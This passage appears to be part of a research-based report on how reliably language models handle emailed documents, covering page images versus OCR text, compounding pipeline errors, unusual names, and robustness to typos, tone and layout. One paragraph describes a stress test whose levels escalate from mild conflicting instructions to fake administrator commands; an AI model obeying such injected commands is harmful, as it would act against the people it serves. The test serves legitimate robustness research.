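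Models make their own mistakes when they have to fill in many fields. In the *ExtractBench* tests, none of the six models returned a valid result for company filings with 369 fields. Of the 103 invalid results across all the documents, 41 were empty and 31 had a stray comma that broke the required format. When a result was valid, about 73% of its fields were right, though Ferguson and colleagues warn that the valid results came mostly from easier documents. An email pipeline usually extracts only a handful of fields, so the credit agreements, which have 13 fields, are a better comparison. The models were all released in 2025 and are well behind current ones.

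There is less evidence about reading emailed spreadsheets. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks mostly used tidy tables, unlike the irregular workbooks of private equity funds. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) uses realistic business workbooks, and the best of four spreadsheet products scored only 15.4% on 30 hard tasks. But those tasks involved building financial models, finding errors and drawing charts, which is much more work than finding the total on an invoice.

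### Page images or parsed text?

A pipeline can avoid the text conversion by sending the model images of the pages. Pottanigari and colleagues compared the two methods on four models, using the same questions and prompt with documents of up to 50 pages, and images usually gave better answers. When the models received whole documents, accuracy on a company's support articles averaged 63% from text and 70% from images. On the public PDFs, it averaged 57% from text and 66% from images. Images took nearly twice as long and cost nearly twice as much.

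The support articles gave images an advantage, since about 94% of the questions about them needed visual evidence such as a screenshot. The text also came from an in-house OCR system that the researchers admit is not the best available. Their more useful finding for a developer is that exactly one of the two formats, text or images, led to a correct answer on 19% to 25% of questions.

Sending both helped some models but not others. With whole support articles, GPT-5.4 improved from 68% with images alone to 73% with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 69% to 62% on the public PDFs.

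A study of business documents at the software company SAP helps explain the different failures. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that models working from images alone made more errors in recognising characters but fewer in deciding which value belonged in which field. This makes sense because a page image keeps the layout, which helps a model tell the amount due from the total of the goods, while good OCR reads digits more accurately. The study used a language model to sort the errors and tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the balance may have shifted. But on the newer *ParseBench-2*, the best specialised parser still beat the best general model working directly from images, by 90.1 to 85.7. That benchmark measures faithful transcription, whereas Pottanigari and colleagues scored answers to questions.

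For Marta's invoice, the choice between images and parsed text depends on which mistake would be worse. Images are probably safer for choosing the right total, and parsed text for copying a bank account number. Price also matters at high volume. *Operationalizing Document AI* (2026), an account of a working document pipeline, gives cost as a reason for sending OCR text to the model, at about four cents for an eight-page document.

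### How errors accumulate

Suppose each of the five steps in the table is right 99% of the time, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If 1,000 emails a day have attachments, about 49 of them go wrong, even though the team responsible for each step can truthfully report 99% accuracy.

Errors in real pipelines are rarely independent. A crumpled receipt photographed in bad light is hard to convert and hard for the model to interpret after conversion, so several steps tend to fail on the same file. This overlap raises the share of emails that come out right, because two errors on one invoice spoil only one invoice. The pipeline would be right 99% of the time if all the errors fell on the same files, and 95% of the time if every error fell on a different file. Independent errors are therefore almost the worst case, provided that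 each step is 99% accurate on the files the firm actually receives.

A pipeline's steps may well be less reliable on photographed invoices than on the clean PDFs developers used to measure them. If each of five steps is 90% reliable on photographed invoices and the steps fail independently, the pipeline gets only about 59% of those invoices right.

Later steps can also repair earlier errors, so the multiplication is too pessimistic. A model that receives "£3,8S0" can work out that the S is a 5, particularly if the goods and the deduction appear above it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, documents with watermarks had an average parsing score of about 80, but 90% of answers were correct. The gap is not a repair rate, because the measures differ, but the model could clearly answer correctly despite some damage to the text. With crossing-out and other meaningful formatting, the parsing score was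 83 but only 53% of answers were correct, because the text contained nothing a model could use to recover what was lost.

A single fault can also affect a whole class of files. A pipeline whose page limit is too low may handle short invoices well for months, but it will fail on every long contract, as both Claude models did on all ten credit agreements.

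## Why do unusual names cause errors?

A pipeline can't use the rest of an email to check the spelling of the sender's name, just as it can't use the rest of an invoice to check for a misread digit in an account number. A wrong name can even look more normal than the right one. If a customer called Osornio writes in and the pipeline records the more common surname "Osorio", probably nobody at the firm will notice.

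The email pipeline may do four things with a name: find it in the text, copy it exactly, split it into parts so that a reply can begin "Dear Priya", and match it to an existing customer. These tasks fail for different reasons, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

### What developers assume about names

In 2010, the programmer Patrick McKenzie published a well-known list of wrong assumptions about names. *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names* (Durusau, 2014) quotes its opening, which explains that a computer system had reported invalid characters in John Graham-Cumming's surname (presumably the hyphen). *Falsehoods Programmers Believe*, a web page that collects such lists, reproduces five of McKenzie's items, including the beliefs that names have an order, that they do not change, and that people have names at all. An edited copy by the programmer jm3 includes the belief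 that "People whose names break my system are weird outliers" who should have had acceptable names, like 田中太郎 (Tanaka Tarō, an ordinary name in Japan).

Guidance from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, describes how names vary. Suppose the pipeline greets each sender either by the first word of their name or by "Mr" or "Ms" followed by the last word.

| Sender | First word | Last word | Usual form of address |
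|---|---|---|---|
| María José Carreño Quiñones | Dear María | Dear Ms Quiñones | María José, or Ms Carreño |
| Yao Ming | Dear Yao | Dear Mr Ming | Ming, or Mr Yao |
| Nguyễn Tấn Dũng | Dear Nguyễn | Dear Mr Dũng | Mr Dũng |
| Isa bin Osman | Dear Isa | Dear Mr Osman | Isa, or Mr Isa |
| Björk Guðmundsdóttir | Dear Björk | Dear Ms Guðmundsdóttir | Björk, or her full name |

The first rule works for Isa and Björk, the second works for Dũng, and neither works for the other two. More rules would help only if the software knew which convention each name followed, and people switch conventions. For example, Yao Ming may write his name as Fred Yao Ming for foreigners.

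Many people in southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only one name. When a form requires a surname, some of them type "." or "Mr." to get past it, so a customer database may already contain such entries. Names can also be a single letter long. Others have lower-case particles ("van der Waals") or a capital in the middle ("McNamara"), and software that standardizes capitalization will damage them.

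Ordinary software that runs before or after the model can mishandle accented letters. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention in their answers, checked the answers against a list of 939 people. The matching program recognised only basic English letters, so it could never match a name that began with a letter like the Polish Ł. A developer who saw only the final count might have blamed the model for the missing names.

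Email adds difficulties of its own. Consider this message:

> From: Harbour Foods Accounts
>
> Could you send the July statement? Thanks, Lek

The text beside an email address in the From line is the *display name*. Here it belongs to a mailbox that several people probably share, and only the sign-off, "Lek", identifies the writer. Lek may be a nickname. According to W3C, Thai people generally use nicknames in informal settings, and these usually have no connection to their formal names, so the firm's contract with Harbour Foods might list the same person as Somchai Wongsakul. "The sender's name" could reasonably mean the display name, the sign-off or the formal name. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Person Name White Paper* (2023) notes that the name in an email greeting is very different from the one on a diploma. A prompt that doesn't say what the name is for leaves a specification gap,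 because "Lek" is right for a greeting but wrong for a contract.

### Finding a name

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether models recognise unusual names as names, in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as Adomite, a surname that resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into five two-sentence texts that would make sense with either a person or a thing. In one, "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site" is followed by a remark that the culprit had probably stayed for a few days. Twelve models had to pick out the personal data. The table gives the share of names that each of two models recognised as people, alongside answers from 204 volunteers.

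| The name resembles | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | 98% | 87% | 87% |
| An organisation | 65% | 59% | 53% |
| A syndrome | 97% | 82% | 79% |
| A mineral | 58% | 12% | 33% |
| A bacterium | 93% | 71% | 77% |
| Nothing (common first names) | 99.6% | 97.4% | 97% |

The volunteers saw a selection of names that models often got wrong, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. But two-thirds of their answers about mineral-like names were wrong, so many of these texts fail the careful-person test. The text about Adomite, for example, doesn't make clear what Adomite is. The texts for place-like names often used "she", and both people and models did much better on those. Pham and colleagues reply that a person might misclassify Adomite but would hardly overlook it, whereas models often left such names out of their answers. This difference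 matters a great deal for software that removes personal data, because it may still remove a name misfiled as a place, but not for the email pipeline, which loses the name either way.

The results also suggest that models rely on the surrounding words to recognise names. For at least a tenth of the names in each unusual group, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the name in some texts but not in others. Rarity had a less consistent effect. Models recognised organisation-like and bacteria-like names more often when they had more search results, but recognition of mineral-like names rose and then fell as search results increased.

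Newer models do much better. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the unusual names without any false detections, and they conclude that the best models may have closed the gap between unusual and common names. These scores are still a few percentage points below the near-perfect ones for common names.

The test leaves out names that are identical to other words, such as May, Chase or Ford. The same researchers' trial of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations without personal details, provides some evidence about such names. Clio's summaries leaked 7.6% of the common names, mostly ones like Austin and Virginia that are also places, compared with 3.9% of the unusual ones. When the user's text asked for the name to stay intact "even if it looks like a typo", the leak rate for unusual names rose to 18.2%. People whose names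 often get "corrected" have good reason to include such a request in an email.

There is less evidence from real records, and it is older. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) had models extract police officers' names from 19 documents in wrongful-conviction files. Working page by page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 10 of 55 one-word names (18%) and 8 of 176 longer ones (5%). Claude 3 Haiku missed 11 of the one-word names and 8 of the longer ones. This looks like strong evidence that one-word names are harder, which would make sense, since "Little" or "White" alone gives a model less information than "Charles Little".

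But eight of the eleven one-word names that Haiku missed came from a single report, according to HRDAG's results for individual documents. Without that report, Haiku missed 3 of 45 one-word names (about 7%) and 8 of 175 longer ones (about 5%), so something about that report may have caused most of the difference. The one-word names were also mostly surnames of people who have first names, so the result is weak evidence about people with only one name.

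A model can also find a real name and attach it to the wrong person, as with Elon Musk and Tom Okafor. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared names that a model extracted from council-meeting transcripts with those a research assistant had recorded. The model found 84% of the surnames the research assistant had recorded, and 78% of the surnames it gave were correct. Nearly half of the mismatched pairs were completely different names. The study attributes most errors to the model assigning names to the wrong stretch of speech rather than inventing them.

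Swapping one name for another helps separate the effect of the name from that of its surroundings. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, using two small models that find personal details in Dutch medical notes. Different names did not significantly lower the share of details found, but changing the format of patients' names lowered it by up to 19.2 percentage points for one model. That model was trained on one hospital's notes, where names presumably appeared in a few fixed formats. The other model was trained on varied synthetic notes, and its share never fell by more than 4.6 points under any change.

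Changing names can also lower the scores of larger models. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of how well models detect insincere politeness between characters in a story, renaming the characters lowered the average scores of four models by 3.5 to 9.7 points, even though the dialogue and plot stayed the same. One likely reason is that the models had seen the stories in training, and the original names helped them remember what happened. A well-known name in an email can also bring in a lot of irrelevant knowledge, which may partly explain how Elon Musk ended up as the sender.

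### Copying a name exactly

After finding a name, a model must copy it letter for letter. It writes one token at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations. Common names are often a single token, while rarer names are split into several. For example, a model may process "Emily" as one token but "Emilee" as two, "Emi" and "lee". Each extra token is another point where the model could switch to a more common spelling. This explanation is plausible, but token counts do not show how often such errors happen.

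Models' spelling errors tend to turn unusual names into familiar ones. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) asked models to modernise the spelling of early printed English texts but leave proper names alone. The best run, by GLM-5.2, got 98% of words right, yet it changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter". A careful person given the same instruction would not have done this, so it is a generalisation failure in a recent model. The task does encourage this error, because the model was correcting nearly everything else.

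*Towards English* (2026) counted how often a translation model altered or dropped names in legal texts translated from English into Mizo, a language of north-east India. The model had to keep 842 names of people, places, institutions and laws unchanged. It copied 814 exactly (96.7%), altered 15 and dropped 13. In one case, it rearranged a statute's title into the official version. In another, it made "District Councils" singular, which could refer to a different body.

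A language model's tendency to replace an unusual name with a more familiar form is hardest to detect when the source is difficult to read. In *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025), a language model helped to transcribe a handwritten Latin court record and wrote "Baryngton" where the scholarly edition has "Elryngton". Both look like English surnames, so a reader without the manuscript would have no reason to doubt "Baryngton".

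Rare names don't cause problems in every task. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on inferring people's ethnicity from their names and found that it was as accurate for surnames absent from the US Census list as for others. The model could use an unfamiliar surname's resemblance to ones it knew. Such resemblances help a model guess where a name comes from, but they also lead it to change Osornio to Osorio.

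Some languages change a name's ending to show its role in the sentence. A Russian email about Kharitonov may contain "Kharitonovu", so the pipeline has to work out the basic form. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes software that replaces names with placeholders before a model sees a document and restores them afterwards. The software stored 30 of 1,027 Russian names wrongly, for example "Timofya" for Timofey, while a check on surnames found no errors among 961 British names. It also restored some surnames in the wrong form, such as the plural "Kharitony". These mistakes came from dictionaries and grammar rules, not a language model.

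### Splitting a name into parts

Software cannot reliably split even a three-word name because the middle word may be a second given name or part of the surname, as Cowan (2011) warned in a comment on the W3C guidance. Endings also cause trouble because software has to distinguish parts of the name, such as "Jr.", from hundreds of qualifications, such as "M.D."

The clearest example of a splitting error comes from *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026), which describes a small model trained to label the parts of names in many languages. An early version labelled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names because it had learned the wrong name order. Korean puts the family name first, but the family name came first in only 3.7% of the names in the training data, compared with 87.8% in the evaluation data. A few surnames cover a large part of Korea's population, so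 rare names had little to do with these errors.

When Graehl put the training names into their usual order, scores for labelling the parts of a name rose by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 points across seven languages. More examples in the wrong order would not have raised these scores. Japanese gained most, while the effect on Korean varied between training runs.

Scores for this task also depend on how a correct label is defined. On one set of English documents, a model's labels had an F1 score of 78% when they had to match the reference exactly, but scored 97% when judged by which characters they covered. In some cases the model had marked "Amara Bell" as one name where the reference marked "Amara" and "Bell" separately, and either choice is acceptable unless the instructions specify one.

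It is often best not to split a name at all. W3C advises storing the full name as the person gives it and asking separately how they would like to be addressed. Asking is hard in an email pipeline, but a sign-off such as "Thanks, Lek" often shows what to call the sender.

### Matching two mentions of one person

The last task is to decide whether "Shubham K Singh" in an email is the same person as "Shubham Kumar Singh" in the customer database. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) addresses this task at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform that checks users' identities. The records contain merged names ("SinghKirtan"), varying transliterations ("Subham" and "Shubham") and honorific suffixes that appear in some records but not others ("Rameshbhai" and "Ramesh"). Some similar names, such as "Vipin" and "Bipin", count as belonging to different people.

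A standard measure of spelling similarity was right on 57.4% of 50,000 real pairs of names, and GPT-4o with worked examples was right on 85.4%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, reached 99.0% after it was trained first to split names into parts and then to match them. None of the test names had appeared in the training data. This is a company's study of its own product, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the result suggests that knowledge of local conventions can matter more than size. The test doesn't measure whether a system can identify people, because the records held only the two names, and no system could have told apart two users called Rajesh Kumar. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) notes that, for historical figures too, transliteration can show that two spellings may be the same name, but not that they belong to the same person.

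A change of script makes it much harder to match two names for the same person, at least for small models. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested models in Marathi on whether two names belonged to one person, using 601 people with a second name, such as a birth name or pseudonym. Qwen2.5-7B correctly matched 35.1% of pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script normally used for Marathi. It correctly rejected nearly all pairs of different people in both scripts. Even the Latin figure is low because matching a pseudonym requires knowledge of the person.

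The follow-up tests help show whether high token counts explain the errors. Devanagari names take about three times as many tokens as Latin ones. Automatically converting them to Latin letters shortened the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but did not reliably improve the answers. The answers did improve reliably with each person's established Latin spelling. The automatic conversions matched that spelling less than 5% of the time, so a familiar spelling probably helped more than a short one.

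The model's threshold for answering "yes" was also too high. When Gopal and colleagues added a constant to its internal score for "yes", its accuracy in Devanagari, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model therefore already contained much of the information needed to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

### Who bears the errors

A name that a pipeline mishandles causes trouble for the same person every time they write, whereas a typing mistake can happen to anyone. Dream11's missed matches stopped legitimate users from completing their identity checks. After the new model arrived, users it still failed to match had to go through customer service.

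Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) tested systems for finding personal data. It reported that the final version found 69% of the data in Swedish text and 71% in Chinese, but 45% in Vietnamese, even though the prompt explained the order of Vietnamese names. Differences between the texts may account for some of that gap. There may be little difference within English. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) tested seven models on British, Australian and Canadian versions of medical records, and the share of details each model found varied by no more than three percentage points across the versions.

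Cultural differences don't always fully explain poor results on names. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation of a small model of that name, reports an average F1 of 0.40 for people's names and 0.78 for email addresses. It attributes the difference to how much names vary between cultures. But the model scored 0.39 on one of the English datasets, so it had trouble with names in English too.

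The unequal treatment begins when software divides a name into tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register through the tokenizers of 12 models. Among 7,469 of the more frequent names, 47.2% of those associated with White voters were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black voters. The figures were 49.8% for men's names and 25.7% for women's. A gap between Black- and White-associated names remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency and length. These figures don't measure errors, and Gopal and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that more tokens mean more mistakes.

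Nayeem and Rafiei mainly studied whether splitting a name into several tokens affects how a model judges people. They compared single-token names with split names of similar length and frequency that were associated with the same race and gender. Inside three small models, the two kinds of name differed in how strongly they were associated with words such as "excellent" or "promising" in settings like hiring and lending. Other properties that weren't measured, such as how often each name appeared in the models' training data, could explain this result.

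Biased judgement is a different fault from inaccuracy. If a pipeline addresses Ms Osornio as "Osorio", it has made an error about her name. If it copies her name correctly but marks her complaint as less urgent than an identical one from Emily Clark, it has treated her unfairly. Better name extraction would fix only the first fault. In an experiment that Nayeem and Rafiei cite, job applicants with White-associated names received about 50% more callbacks than otherwise comparable applicants with Black-associated names, though the employers could presumably read all the names correctly.

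## How much do typos, wording and layout change the answer?

A change to an email's spelling or layout usually shouldn't change what a pipeline does with it. Priya Nair's request for the March invoice could have arrived like this:

> From: Priya Nair
>
> hi cud you resned the march invoice and tell me when paymnet is due?? thx priya

A careful person would still list two requests and file the email under billing. To test whether a model does the same, researchers make a controlled change, called a *perturbation*, to an input and compare the model's answers before and after. *Robustness* here means the share of correct answers that stay correct after such changes.

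Average accuracy can hide a lack of robustness. Suppose a pipeline handles 80 of 100 emails correctly, and still handles 80 correctly after someone adds typos to all of them. It may now get 8 of the original 80 wrong and 8 of the other 20 right. In that case, it still handles only 72 of the original 80 correctly, so its robustness is 90%. Developers can see this only by comparing results email by email.

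*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on many versions of each question and separates the variance due to the changes between versions from the variance due to question difficulty. If *p* is the share of a question's versions that a model answers correctly, the variance due to the changes is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all questions, and the variance due to difficulty is the variance of *p* between questions. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right in every version and the other 20 wrong in every version scores 80%, and all its variance comes from difficulty. A model that gets every question right in 80% of its versions also scores 80%, but all its variance comes from the changes.

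For most of the open models Romanou and colleagues tested (models anyone can download), the changes accounted for roughly half of the variance, compared with more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because they ran each version only once and a model may answer the same text differently on a second run.

### The early evidence

Much of the early work varied the developer's prompt rather than the input. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, which searches for a prompt's best and worst layouts. It changes only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label, so "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:". LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between layouts of the same task.

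That maximum is widely quoted, but the median difference across models and tasks was 7.5 points. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. Typos will continue to appear in new emails, but a developer chooses the layout once, which is a reason to try several first.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution method. Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems. New numbers caused more variation than new names. Most models also did better on the original problems than on a typical new set, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy far more, by over 65% for one model.

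### A graded test of seven kinds of change

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven families of change to the same 100 problems at increasing strength. Six families keep the correct answer the same: paraphrase, typos and similar noise, layout, irrelevant sentences, on-topic padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should decline or point out the fault.

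Each family has five levels. A language model generated 5,673 candidate tests, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them, for example because a supposedly harmless change had altered the meaning, leaving 4,473. For most families, Golsefid set the level by measuring how much of the text had changed, since a generator told to make a heavy change may make a light one. The levels for conflicting instructions rise from mild suggestions to fake administrator commands. The levels for unanswerable problems are just five different kinds of problem.

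The *collapse point* is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on unchanged problems. The threshold is 78.4% for o4-mini, which got 98% of the unchanged problems right, and 57.8% for the weaker Phi-4-mini. Using a relative threshold allows a fair comparison between strong and weak models, but it misses smaller losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash could drop from 94% to 76%, making four times as many errors, without reaching a collapse point.

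The table shows each model's *stability*, which is its percentage score with more weight on heavily changed problems. The collapse level, if any, is in brackets.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 (2) |
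| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 (1) | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 (3) | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 (5) | 74.0 (5) | 69.2 (2) | 56.1 (4) |
| Unanswerable | 69.5 (3) | 66.2 (3) | 70.9 (3) | 76.8 (5) |

Paraphrasing, typos and layout changes barely affected the two strongest models. GPT-4o mini handled typos fairly well but added text badly, while Phi-4-mini did the reverse. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that handles one kind of messy input will handle another.

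Accuracy combined across the families is a misleading measure of how much typos and rewording matter. At level 5, o4-mini's overall accuracy was only 65%, but Golsefid traces the drop mainly to problems with an impossible premise. The three larger models recognised only 7% to 8% of these problems and otherwise carried on calculating, although they usually noticed when a problem left out essential information.

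All the problems were school arithmetic, and the models are much less capable than those of late 2026. The automatic checks also kept every original number intact, so the test excluded typos in numbers, which may be the most damaging kind.

### Typos in words and typos in numbers

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included typos in numbers as well as words. They altered 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replacements and to 56.9% with swaps. Inserting fillers such as "um" made almost no difference.

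Character swaps in arithmetic problems that four small models had originally solved led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they changed a number and 33% of the time when they didn't. Some of the errors behind the higher figure shouldn't count against the models, because a mistyped number can look correct. If Marta Lindqvist types £2,400 for £4,200, a careful person with only her email will also record £2,400, and a spell-checker won't flag it. But a person can easily read "meltde" as "melted", so the errors caused by misspelt words are generalisation failures.

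The location of a typo matters even when a question stays readable. In another experiment, typos in the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21 points, while typos in an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points. Misspelling the product a customer wants is therefore much more likely to cause an error than misspelling "regards".

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to typos breaking familiar words into unusual tokens, much as rare names split into several pieces. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because character confusions typical of scanning software split words even more than swaps did but did less harm. Llama-3.3-70B's arithmetic score fell from 95% to 91% with these confusions, compared with 79% after swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the fragments left by scanning errors are more familiar to the model. That is plausible, but the comparison used only 100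 examples.

Larger models also lose accuracy. Across four benchmarks, wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with its reasoning mode off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only about two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average loss across three kinds of word-level change fell from 2.8 points to 2.4. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning makes typos more or less harmful. The GPT-5.4 result is the more surprising, and it comes from a much smaller sample than the results for the open models.

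Figures from different studies aren't directly comparable, because researchers have written their own slightly different versions of each change. *perturber* (2026) catalogues 68 standard perturbations to address this. Altering one word in ten is a lot, since it means five typos in a 50-word email. But real emails can combine several faults. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes to the same questions, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B fell by as much as 45%.

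Even a modest effect adds up over many inputs. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites an estimate that roughly 14% of health searches contain typos. If a firm received 5,000 emails a day and the same share contained typos, and typos made each affected email five percentage points more likely to fail, the firm would have 35 extra failures a day.

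*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on classifying 500 user requests, a task closer to assigning an email to a category. Typos reduced accuracy the most. Swapping adjacent words lowered it by about two points on average, removing punctuation had almost no effect, and putting everything in lower case had no measurable effect. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate model on clean requests but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B. A team that chooses a model by its score on clean examples could therefore pick one that handles typos poorly.

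Hand-written rules may handle typos worse than a model does. *GLARE* (2026) compared a small trained model with hand-written rules for turning questions into database queries. When questions contained spelling errors, the model produced the right query 79.6% of the time and the rules 48.7%. The model gave the same query for 94.1% of paraphrases, so about one rewording in 17 changed the query.

Some typos have more than one sensible correction. "We can nowt take delivery on Friday" could mean "now" or "not", and a pipeline that guesses wrong without asking may send a lorry when the warehouse is closed. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes 20,000 training examples meant to teach a model to ask for clarification when guessing could mislead. The developers left these examples out of the final training run, but included others based on misspellings and on dialect mixed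 with standard Arabic. There is less evidence about how often mixed languages cause errors than about how often English typos do.

### Rude customers and worried patients

Tone has a smaller and less predictable effect on factual questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put phrases ranging from flattery to death threats before 570 multiple-choice questions. Across seven tones, accuracy varied by 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 12.5 points for the cheaper Flash Lite. Threats slightly improved Flash's score but lowered GPT-5 nano's from 82.4% to 71.2%.

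These results don't support general advice to be polite or rude. In an earlier trial with 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar found GPT-4o four points more accurate with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. When they tested those questions again, the gap was 0.4 points. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts usually did slightly worse, and that Gemini was fairly stable.

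Tone may also matter to the task. An angry email about an invoice contains the same request as a calm one, but the firm might want to answer it sooner. If the pipeline marks emails as urgent, the prompt has to specify whether anger makes an email urgent.

Medical advice is a harder case, because patients can describe the same symptoms in different styles. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message*, using about 200 patient messages, some generated by GPT-4 and others from a Reddit forum. They changed the messages in nine ways, such as adding typos or extra spaces, changing the capitalisation, and making the tone more hesitant or dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4, then gave medical advice in response to the messages.

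The table shows how much more often altering a message changed the advice about managing at home than rerunning the original did. It also shows the increase in cases where a model switched to recommending home care for someone who needed more than that.

| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed (points) | Wrong switch to home care (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 |
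| All lower case | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Hesitant tone | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | +12.9 | +5.9 |

These harmful errors became more common but overall accuracy didn't change, so other answers must have improved. Averages are therefore misleading when the two kinds of error have very different consequences. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

In a second experiment in *The Medium is the Message*, the models diagnosed exam-style cases, and edits to the cases lowered their accuracy by about seven points on average. This result is harder to interpret because the loss was similar for typos, capital letters and a change of the patient's gender. One possible explanation is that the models had seen the original cases in training, so almost any edit made the cases harder to recall.

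*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that included three of the same researchers, compared five models with ten doctors. Most of the models were newer than those in the first study, but none were from 2026. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. A dramatic tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

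Rewriting a message in a dramatic tone might make the symptoms sound worse, in which case the advice should change. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only the cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions. Across changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, while that of Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B fell by 13 to 14. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because the researchers had selected cases where most doctors' recommendations stayed the same.

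The follow-up confirms that tone can affect medical advice, but the errors went in the opposite direction. In 2025 the models shifted towards recommending too little care, and in 2026 they tended to recommend too much. The follow-up didn't test typos or spacing. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using cases rewritten in a patient's voice. It concludes that the design of the test accounts for part of the triage failure that such studies measure.

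### Is the model inconsistent, or only the scoring?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise. If the expected answer is "B" and the model writes "the second option", strict matching marks it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors explain much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions and compared rigid scoring with scoring by another model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

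On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under rigid scoring, which compared the probabilities Gemma-2 gave to the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when a model judged the meaning of the answers instead. Sclar and colleagues also ranked options by probability, so part of their 76-point maximum probably comes from the scoring method.

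But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Across all 12 prompts, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73% of the questions. The figure was 86% for one set of science questions and 52% for a harder set. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of consistency, but on more than a quarter of the questions, at least one harmless rewording changed whether the answer was right.

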